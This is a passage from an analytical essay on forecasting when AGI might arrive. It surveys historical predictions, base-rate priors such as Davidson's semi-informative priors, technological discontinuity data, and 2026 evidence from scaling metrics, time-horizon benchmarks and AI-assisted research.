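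In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon, who had worked with Allen Newell on some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Both achievements took about thirty years longer than he predicted. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. A few months earlier, a program by William McCune had proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s.

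Deep Blue used a method that Claude Shannon had explained in 1950, in which a computer searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions. It did this for about 200 million positions a second, on specially designed chips. Simon and Newell had hoped that programs could search much less by using rules of thumb, as people do. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec called it a "giant mistake" to try to copy only the conscious surface of human thought, because most intuition is unconscious and needs enormous computing power. Chess supports him at least to the extent that the winning method relied on enormous computing power.

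Kurzweil's forecast for chess was much better. In 1990, he extended the trend in the playing strength of chess programs and predicted that a computer would beat the best human by 2000. He had two advantages that forecasters of AGI lack. Chess ratings put people and programs on one scale, so he could see how far programs had to go, and faster searching was already making them steadily stronger. For AGI, Evans objects that nobody knows where human intelligence belongs on the chart.

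Early AI researchers were often too optimistic, as Simon was again in 1960 and Minsky in 1970, and the funders of the Strategic Computing Initiative made the same mistake. These failures do not show that AI forecasts are always too early, since Cotra's critics say hers was too late. Turing and Simon both guessed what AI would require, and neither had measured how performance would improve as computers got closer to that requirement.

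### When an invention changes the economy

Even an accurate date for an invention is little help in predicting when it will affect the economy. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compares computers with electric power.

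Thomas Edison opened his first public power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until about 1920. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners built them several storeys high and arranged the machines around the shafts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because a factory could then be a single storey laid out to suit the flow of work. Owners had little reason to rebuild until their old factories wore out, and managers and architects had to learn the new designs. Productivity in American manufacturing grew much faster in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to electric motors.

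David suggested that computers might follow a similar course. American productivity growth did roughly double in the mid-1990s, about fifty years after ENIAC, although it slowed again about a decade later. The comparison explains well why a delay can happen, but we cannot predict from one earlier technology how long the next delay will be.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish improvements in AI methods, the products that use them, and the slower changes in how people and organisations work. They expect the changes in work to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. People who try a tool quickly may still take years to reorganise their work around it. One survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that this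 amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

This is a good argument against assuming that AGI would transform the economy within a year or two. It is a much weaker argument that AGI is far away, because slow adoption affects research only by reducing the revenue that funds it. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expected little effect on GDP until AI was powerful enough to bypass the human economy. If he is right, we could not tell from productivity statistics that AI was about to reach that point.

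A sufficiently capable AI might also shorten the delay. Factory owners had to rebuild before they could benefit from electric motors, while AI companies can use a new system in their own research as soon as it works. Davidson builds his model around this possibility, but he also assumes that the research gains carry over to the rest of the economy, where hospitals, courts and power grids would still have to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is most relevant to that assumption.

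The atomic bomb is a poor guide to the delay between building a technology and seeing its effects. The United States used it in war three weeks after the first test, because one government had paid for it, owned it and had already decided how to use it. Developers of most AI have to find customers. Someone could therefore accept a forecast of AGI in 2030 and still expect transformative AI, which is defined by its effects, decades later.

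## Counting past technologies instead of choosing them

Hand-picked comparisons for AGI, such as the bomb, the dynamo or Babbage's engine, reveal little about how technologies usually turn out. An alternative is to define a group of cases before looking at their outcomes, count how many succeeded and how quickly, and use that frequency as the starting point for a new case. Forecasters call the group a reference class and the frequency a base rate. Insurers use this method when they price a new driver's policy from the accident records of other drivers of the same age.

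Davidson (2021) applies the method to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation that had commissioned Cotra's. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Since then this person has heard only how much effort researchers put in each year and that AGI has not arrived, so they don't know that language models exist or whether anyone has a theory of intelligence. Davidson calculates the probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

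### Laplace's rule

He starts from a puzzle the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace posed about the sunrise. Suppose all someone knows about the sun is that it has risen on each of the last *N* days. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of this chance is equally likely at the outset. After *N* sunrises, the chance of another tomorrow is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise, calculated as if the person had also seen one earlier day with a sunrise and one without.

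Under Laplace's rule, each year without AGI counts as a failed trial. After 64 such years, from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in the next year and a 20 percent chance by 2036.

Davidson rejects this result because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within ten years. The second figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of one-year trials. It falls to 83 percent with two-year trials and rises to 99 percent with one-month trials, because the rule gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success however long it lasts.

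A popular rule of thumb has the same flaw. People sometimes reason that whatever has lasted until now will probably last about as long again. By this logic, a building that went up a month ago will probably come down in about another month. We can reject that prediction because we know how long buildings usually last, and Davidson wanted to use similar knowledge about ambitious research.

### A lower starting point

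He lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, which we can write as 1/φ. If φ is 300, it is as if the forecaster had already seen one success and 299 failures. After *n* real years of failure, there is still one success, now among 300 + *n* observations. In general:

chance of AGI in the next year = 1 ÷ (φ + *n*)

Multiplying the chances of failure in each of the next *m* years, and subtracting the result from 1, gives:

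chance of AGI in the next *m* years = *m* ÷ (φ + *n* + *m* − 1)

By the start of 2026, *n* was 70. With φ = 300, the chance is 1/370 (0.27 percent) for the next year and 10/379 (2.6 percent) for the next ten years. Laplace's rule, the special case where φ = 2, gives 12 percent for the same ten years.

The hazard rate was constant in the two-stage model of discovery and engineering, but here it falls, because each year without AGI is some evidence that AGI is hard. It falls slowly, from 1/300 to 1/370 over seventy years, because someone who expected a long wait learns little when it happens. Davidson also tried counting each failure twice, which lowered his figure for 2036 only from 4.2 to 3.6 percent.

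So decades of failure cannot by themselves justify a tiny probability of AGI, because a tiny probability requires a very large φ. Bouchard put the chance of AGI in the next decade at "much less than 0.01%", which would require a φ of more than about 100,000. Anyone using that φ in 1956 would have had to believe that AGI would probably take more than 100,000 years.

### Where 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson derived φ from four reference classes. The last column of the table applies his formula to the ten years from 2026.

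| Reference class | Davidson's reasoning | First-year chance | Ten years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Cautiously, a 25% chance of success within 100 years; optimistically, 50% within 50 years | 1/300 to 1/50 | 2.6% to 7.8% |
| High-impact technology that some field was trying to build in 2020 | Of about ten, fewer than 0.5 should arrive per decade | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
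| Technology that transforms work and society | Perhaps two such changes in history | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures is solved each year | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

Davidson considers the first class the most informative. His supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* counts a technology as feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within decades. It lists 11 scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields where researchers are still trying. If researchers in another 11 fields had worked for a century without success, the share of fields that succeeded within 75 years would fall from about half to 27 percent. Davidson's cautious estimate is meant to allow for this, but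 he had no count of the failures.

The second class is a check on the method. A reader of the forum announcement, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, suggested that the same prior should also apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and technology that stops people from ageing. If ten such technologies each had AGI's 2.6 percent chance per decade, about one would arrive every 38 years. That is not absurd, but a much higher chance would imply more revolutions than people have ever seen.

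The mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He favours a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which corresponds to 0.9 to 5.6 percent for the ten years from 2026.

The start date matters less than one might expect. With φ = 300, counting from 1956 gives a 4.2 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Counting from 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy roughly the computing power of a brain, raises it to 4.8 percent. Counting from 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols, lowers it to 2.3 percent. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, would give 0.2 percent. Davidson objects that this treats an ancient year as equal to a modern one. If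 each year counts in proportion to the technological progress made in it, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 add up to about 139 modern ones, and the chance rises to about 3 percent.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should arguably count for more than one in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tried a version in which a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He set it up to match the results of counting calendar years if AI research had grown by 4.3 percent a year, the long-run rate for American research as a whole. He estimated from the number of published papers that it actually grew by about 11 percent a year, so each calendar year counts as about two and a half years at the long-run rate. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4 to 8 percent, and the ten-year chance from 2026 rises from 2.6 to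 about 5 percent.

In another version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. This gives a 15 percent probability by 2036. The estimate is higher partly because spending is rising rapidly and partly because a recent start date gets half the weight. The table shows his results for 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
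|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Steady growth can raise the forecast only up to a limit, because it adds past failures as well as future trials. With a 1956 start, the ten-year forecast from 2026 cannot exceed 10/80, or 12.5 percent, however fast that growth is. A higher forecast requires assuming that growth has accelerated or that the earlier decades should not count.

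Growth in computing power has accelerated. Davidson gave equal weight to two scenarios for the most expensive training run by 2036, one costing $100 million and the other $100 billion. The lower one is out of date, since OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Dropping that scenario would raise the computing-power figure from 15 to 20 percent.

Davidson averaged the versions, allowed a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent, and a 20 percent chance by 2100. He also calculated that the 8 percent estimate would fall to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, which makes 4.6 percent the more relevant figure now.

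### What the isolated forecaster misses

Davidson's estimate would, by design, be the same whether the best AI systems of 2026 could barely play chess or could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The estimate is a prior, a probability to hold before looking at more specific evidence, and he says people who trust such evidence should rely on his numbers less.

The history of the bomb shows how much this kind of counting can leave out. In January 1939, a physicist who counted from Szilard's idea in 1933, also with φ = 300, would have given a bomb a 2.3 percent chance of arriving by the end of 1945. The discovery of fission a few weeks earlier would not have changed the number, because the formula has no input for discoveries. The physicists who heard about fission that month clearly had a reason to raise their estimates, although a single event that happens despite a 2.3 percent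 forecast does not discredit the method.

A fairer test would use many technologies. Davidson proposed collecting things that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and checking how well his method would have performed, but he left this for future research.

Other critics object to the idea of trials. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the model treats AGI development as a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success. A commenter on the forum copy called the idea of a "first trial" meaningless for AGI and the resulting prior useless. Nobody could have built AGI in 1956, whatever φ is, but a forecaster can choose φ without considering the first year, by asking how likely success seemed within a century. An answer of 25 percent corresponds to a φ of 300.

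Davidson also tested a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, while keeping the chance of success within the first century at 25 percent. The figure for 2036 rises from 4.2 to 5.4 percent with two achievements and to 6.9 percent with a hundred, because early success becomes almost impossible and more of the 25 percent falls in later decades. This version doesn't specify how many achievements remain, possibly only one. Anyone who thinks that all six of Bouchard's problems are still unsolved should expect a longer wait, but supporting that view would require evidence about AI that Davidson's method deliberately excludes.

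### Sudden jumps in 38 trends

Researchers have also counted how often technologies improve suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps far ahead of past trends. The researchers collected likely examples, chose something measurable about each, worked out the earlier rate of progress, and used that rate to express each jump in years. If a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

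The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of which were at least a hundred years. Many of these came from records too patchy to be sure of the earlier trend. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend. The table lists them with the approximate size of each jump. The last column is a rough judgement about what the builders knew, which AI Impacts did not record.

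| Event | What jumped | Size in years | Did a theory explain it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | No |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 | Yes |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Mostly |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Yes |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | Yes |
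| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Yes |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | 7,000 | Yes |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | 500 | Yes |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | No |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one jump of this kind. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper limit for similar technologies, because it looked for trends that might contain jumps. Such jumps averaged about one per trend per thousand years, or roughly a 1 percent chance per decade. Two of the trends came from AI. The playing strength of chess programs had no jump of even ten years' progress from 1984 to 2018, and neither did image-recognition accuracy when AlexNet won its competition in 2012.

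Nuclear weapons are therefore extreme even in a collection of extreme cases, with a jump more than three times as large as the first telegraph cable's. This makes the bomb one of the least typical examples of technological progress on record.

The size of the bomb's jump also depends on how one extends the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the best explosives went from about half to twice the effectiveness of TNT over roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. If explosives had kept quadrupling in effectiveness every thousand years, they would have taken about 5,600 years to reach that level, similar to AI Impacts' figure of 7,000. If they had kept improving by the same amount each millennium, they would have taken three million years.

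A measure can jump suddenly even when the underlying technology improves steadily. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but they could not set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly 1,600 miles without stopping. Once they could, years of gradual gains in speed appeared in the record at once. Grace points out that someone watching both speed and range could have predicted the similar jump from missiles.

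### The bomb and the pile

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, had warned earlier, in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), that people confuse two kinds of sudden change in nuclear technology. One is the leap in explosive power between 1940 and 1945, and the other is the threshold that a single pile of uranium crosses at its critical mass. Yudkowsky and others compare self-improving AI with the pile, not with the history of explosives.

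The pile's threshold does not explain the leap in explosive power. Chemical explosives also work by chain reaction. The leap came from switching to nuclear energy, and no energy source of intermediate strength existed. Grace considers the objection that the need for a critical mass might have prevented people from building small, weak nuclear weapons first. But nobody knew before 1938 that concentrating uranium mattered. Even if the weapons had grown stronger gradually over the next seven years, each year would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

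She concludes that the leap in explosive power gives no particular reason to expect AI to arrive abruptly, since AI has no obvious counterpart to the change from chemical to nuclear energy. This seems right. The nuclear pile may still be a good analogy for self-improving AI, but that depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next, and we can't learn that from explosives.

### From invention to use

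Economists have measured how long inventions take to reach users. Edwin Mansfield surveyed 76 large American firms and reported in 1991 that new products that depended on recent academic research went on sale an average of about seven years after the research ended. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found in 2010 that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. The averages differ so much because a first sale by one firm comes much earlier than adoption across a whole country.

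Both studies measure time after the discovery, so they are evidence about engineering and adoption but not about the wait for a missing idea. They also include only technologies that arrived. Fusion power would lengthen Mansfield's average considerably, but it can't be included because it has no date of first sale. Someone who believes that AI researchers already have the right method could use seven years as a rough guess for the engineering time, though that guess comes from successful commercial products.

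### Which class AGI belongs to

Every case belongs to many reference classes, and each can give a different frequency, which is known as the reference class problem. Davidson's reviewers suggested several classes that he had not used. These included ordinary business problems and the wildest ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, cheap gold from lead and flying to the Moon. Ancient ambitions would probably make AGI look very distant, while business problems might make it look close. Another suggestion was the time from a technology's conception to its realisation, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wrights.

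Davidson's remedy was to combine classes. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his shorter summary on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), says that he deliberately included some that suggest high probabilities and some that suggest low ones. This guards against relying on a single convenient class, but the result still depends on which classes he thought of and how he weighted them. He chose these four because he could extract numbers from them, not because he thought they were the most relevant.

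Base rates therefore reduce the freedom to choose examples without removing it. They still improve on a single analogy, because a critic can see which class someone used, propose another and calculate the difference. Within Davidson's preferred range, the choice of class changes the ten-year figure by a factor of about six. In the bomb analogy, choosing 1933, 1938 or 1942 as the counterpart of today changes the implied wait by a factor of up to four.

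### The missing test

None of these counts compares technologies whose builders understood the mechanism with technologies whose builders did not. Davidson sorted cases by ambition and impact. AI Impacts sorted its trends by what they measure, such as a physical property or a usable product. Grace (2015) planned to ask a related but different question, whether fast progress usually follows a great intellectual insight or the discovery of a new natural phenomenon. No well-known dataset records, for a broad sample of technologies, what the builders understood at each stage and how long the work then took. Without such a dataset, neither side in the dispute over the bomb analogy can show that its favourite cases are typical.

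The ten jumps in the table above can't replace a count of past technologies. A theory explained most of them in advance, but that is true of most modern engineering, so the proportion means little without a matching count of trends that did not jump. The superconductor example also shows that a theory can mislead. After 1957, physicists thought their theory of superconductivity ruled out the effect above about 30 kelvin. In 1987 a ceramic superconducted above 90 kelvin, and physicists still disagree about why.

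A proper dataset would need to include projects that failed or are still going, because completed inventions alone can't show how often ignorance of the mechanism stops a project. It would also need to record what was known each year. The bomb's mechanism was unknown in 1933 but known by 1942, so a single label would hide the change that matters. Ideally, the people judging what the builders knew would not know how long the project took, since they might otherwise assume that builders who succeeded quickly had a good theory.

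Critics of the bomb analogy should expect a much higher hazard rate once the mechanism is known, while those who think devices usually precede theory should expect a smaller difference. Suppose that 40 percent of projects with a known mechanism succeed within 20 years, compared with 20 percent of the others. Researchers would need about 80 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. People on both sides have been arguing from about half a dozen cases. Even with 160 projects, a forecaster would have to judge how much AI researchers know today to decide which group's rate applies to AGI.

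## How much of the mechanism of AGI is known in late 2026

People who compare AI research with nuclear physics usually have 1933, 1939 or 1942 in mind. In 1933 Szilard had outlined a chain reaction but knew of no element that would sustain one. By the spring of 1939 physicists had seen uranium release extra neutrons but did not know whether a reaction would keep going. By late 1942 the bomb project had a principle and a roadmap. If AI research is at the 1942 stage, somebody already has a method that will reach AGI with enough money and engineering. If it is at the 1933 stage, an essential part is missing and nobody knows where to find it.

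### What the scaling trend measures

People who think researchers already have the principle usually mean scaling, which here means training a large network to predict text, then doing it again with more computing power and data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writes that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. In November 2026 he published OpenAI's record of how well its models predict, which AI companies normally keep secret. The measure is the logarithm of perplexity:

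log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next, and *n* is the number of tokens in the test text. A perfect predictor would score zero. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the test text was a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI had kept out of training. The scores in the table come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. The middle column converts each score into a typical probability for the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

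| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What OpenAI says appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

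To forecast a model's abilities from its training budget, a planner needs to know how computing power affects how well the model predicts, and how that affects what it can do. Researchers have measured the first relation for years. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a model's loss, or log-perplexity, fell in proportion to computing power raised to the power of about −0.05. Ten times the computing power therefore cut the loss by about 11 percent. A company can use such a curve to estimate how well a model will predict before paying to train it.

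The relation between prediction and ability is much less clear. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at these scores. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores.

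Prediction scores also don't reflect much of what has made AI better. As thezvi points out, GPT-5.2 predicted little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and from teaching models to reason at length before answering. In a November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said the law for prediction looked almost like a law of physics, and that he knew of no equally clean law for the newer kind of training.

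Part of the trend may come from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model scores 0.90 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the whole text equally well will score 1.00 per token. Critics worry that OpenAI did not correct for this, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. thezvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text. No other company has published comparable figures.

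### What money can buy

OpenAI's record supplies part of what Levin and Maas call a production function, one of their six signals of a runway. Another signal is that progress depends more on equipment than on ideas, and AI has changed a great deal in this respect. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent $12 million on computing power to train GPT-3, and they expected a sprint to AGI to cost more than private companies could pay. In 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending between them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is about 2.3 percent of US GDP (roughly $32 trillion), nearly six times the 0.4 percent that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each took at their peak.

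Much of this money has little to do with building AGI. Data centres run existing products for paying customers, and Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses. Spending on AGI would reach the benchmark only if it made up about 18 percent of the total, and outsiders cannot check whether it does. A narrower count that includes only experiments is far smaller. Patel cited public estimates that a company like OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on them, or about 0.02 percent of US GDP. Although the total is strong evidence that AI has become capital-intensive, it is only weak evidence that anyone is funding a rapid effort to build AGI.

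Sutskever told Patel that developing new ideas takes far less computing hardware than building the best products. Researchers built AlexNet on two graphics chips. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment. If AGI still needs an idea of this kind, most of the $725 billion is not being spent on finding it.

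More teams are at least looking for such ideas. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion. Averaged per year, that is less than 2 percent of what the four large companies planned to spend in 2026. Levin and Maas list several parallel approaches as one of their signals, but there may be fewer approaches than laboratories. Sutskever complained in 2025 that there were more companies than ideas, because the success of scaling had led everyone to do the same thing. Fewer than 35 percent of the new laboratories had released a commercial product, so it is hard to tell how different their methods are.

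The speed of feedback varies with the task. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, so a model can attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from each success. In Ord's counterexample, an AI learning to run a café by trial and error might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Some experience also takes years to acquire, such as handling crises that occur once a decade. AI has advanced fastest where feedback is quick, as Levin and Maas's argument would suggest, and it is unclear how much of AGI lies outside those areas.

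AI researchers have no agreed list of the sub-problems in building AGI. Sutskever thinks the central one is reliable generalisation, and Bouchard lists six. OpenAI's plan partly avoids the need for a list. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, which could look for the missing pieces itself. That is a clear engineering goal, but if the automated researcher needs one of those pieces to work, people will have to find it first.

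### How the companies are behaving

The last of Levin and Maas's signals is the behavior of well-informed actors. In 2020 even OpenAI avoided strong public claims that its methods would scale to AGI. By November 2026 it was asking for limits on superintelligence. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before developers pass each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, attributes the proposal to Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company. OpenAI also says that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at "a real competitive cost".

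Its rival Anthropic gave a similar warning in the document it filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public. According to thezvi's *AI #193*, Anthropic wrote in an amended version that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Companies can be sued over misleading statements in such filings, so this statement is more credible than a remark on a podcast. But lawyers also tend to list every risk they can think of, and a company selling shares has little to lose by sounding close to a breakthrough.

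These are signs that people inside the companies take the possibility of very powerful AI seriously, but not that they have a roadmap. Szilard took burdensome precautions in 1939, when Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten percent, and both men were reasonable. Investors also behave as if the matter is unsettled. The same issue of thezvi's newsletter describes OpenAI as struggling to raise funds, although at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

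### Evidence that the present method is enough

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, but said that METR's tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

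The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. Ord objects that even if the trend continues perfectly, nobody knows which horizon would count as AGI. The table shows how much the choice of horizon matters. It starts from 16 hours in March 2026 and counts only working hours.

| Horizon that counts as AGI | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
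|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 2027 | 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 2028 | 2030 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 2030 | 2033 |

The dates are close together because growth is exponential, so even a very poor guess about the threshold for AGI shifts the date by only a few years. This is the best argument for taking the trend seriously without a theory. But it depends on the trend continuing for up to 12 more doublings and on the tasks being representative. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have clear criteria for success, and a system that fails half the time would not replace many workers.

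Results on unfamiliar problems are harder for a sceptic to explain. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored about half a percent. In September the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 percent with standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The 37-point gap is a reason to be careful about what exactly improved, but even the lower score is far above the best score in March.

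AI improved almost as fast at mathematics. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems and later solved the one problem that no AI had solved.

Systems trained in broadly the same way, by prediction and practice, have learned conversation, programming, advanced mathematics and unfamiliar games. This makes it harder to believe the warning from critics such as Mitchell that each success might come from a method that can't lead to AGI. If it couldn't, we would expect it to fail in at least one of these areas. But people can check the answers quickly in nearly all of them, so the successes are weaker evidence about work where they can't.

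Ord also argues that each time AI reaches the top of a benchmark, people discover another layer of ability above it, and that nobody knows how many layers remain. He was impressed when an AI system disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős by connecting two areas that people had not known to be related. But mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking and sometimes invent new fields, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. Ord said in 2026 that AI had not shown it could do this, though he did not rule out that it soon would.

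### AI that works on AI

Unlike an unfinished bomb, an unfinished AI system can help to finish itself. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work. The same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human help, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

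An outside test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, and newer models have appeared since. Still, the outcome fits Ord's view that programming may not be what limits AI research. Someone also has to choose the experiments, notice which conceptual problems matter and think of new designs.

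OpenAI credits automation with only part of its recent progress. According to the Free Press Journal, the company attributes the steep improvement in its prediction scores in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power. Pachocki expects automation to contribute more in future. Simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and he thinks AI could find many of them at once, "as soon as 2027". He cites mathematics, where an upgraded model suddenly began to answer one open question after another. The comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because checking a proof takes few resources, while researchers may have to train a large model to find out whether a new idea works at scale.

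If AI does speed up research, AGI could arrive early even if the present method is not enough. Suppose a forecaster using the earlier two-stage model is sure that a discovery is still missing, expects it to take 30 years on average, and allows seven more years for engineering. That forecaster should give AGI a 10 percent chance within ten years. If AI cuts the average wait for the discovery to ten years, the chance rises to 26 percent. If it also cuts the engineering to three years, the chance is 50 percent. These inputs are only illustrations, but they show why "something is missing" is a weaker argument for a late date than it was when people had to do all the searching.

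### The case that something is missing

LeCun, one of the best-known critics of the current method, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He has argued for years that a system must learn how the physical world behaves before it can plan well, and that text alone is a poor way to learn this. He thinks researchers are building the wrong device, but he is not demanding a theory first, since in 2017 he defended building devices before anyone could explain them. The results in mathematics and programming do not refute him, because neither requires much knowledge of physical objects. However, they make his claim less relevant to anyone who would call a system AGI, or transformative, for its intellectual work alone.

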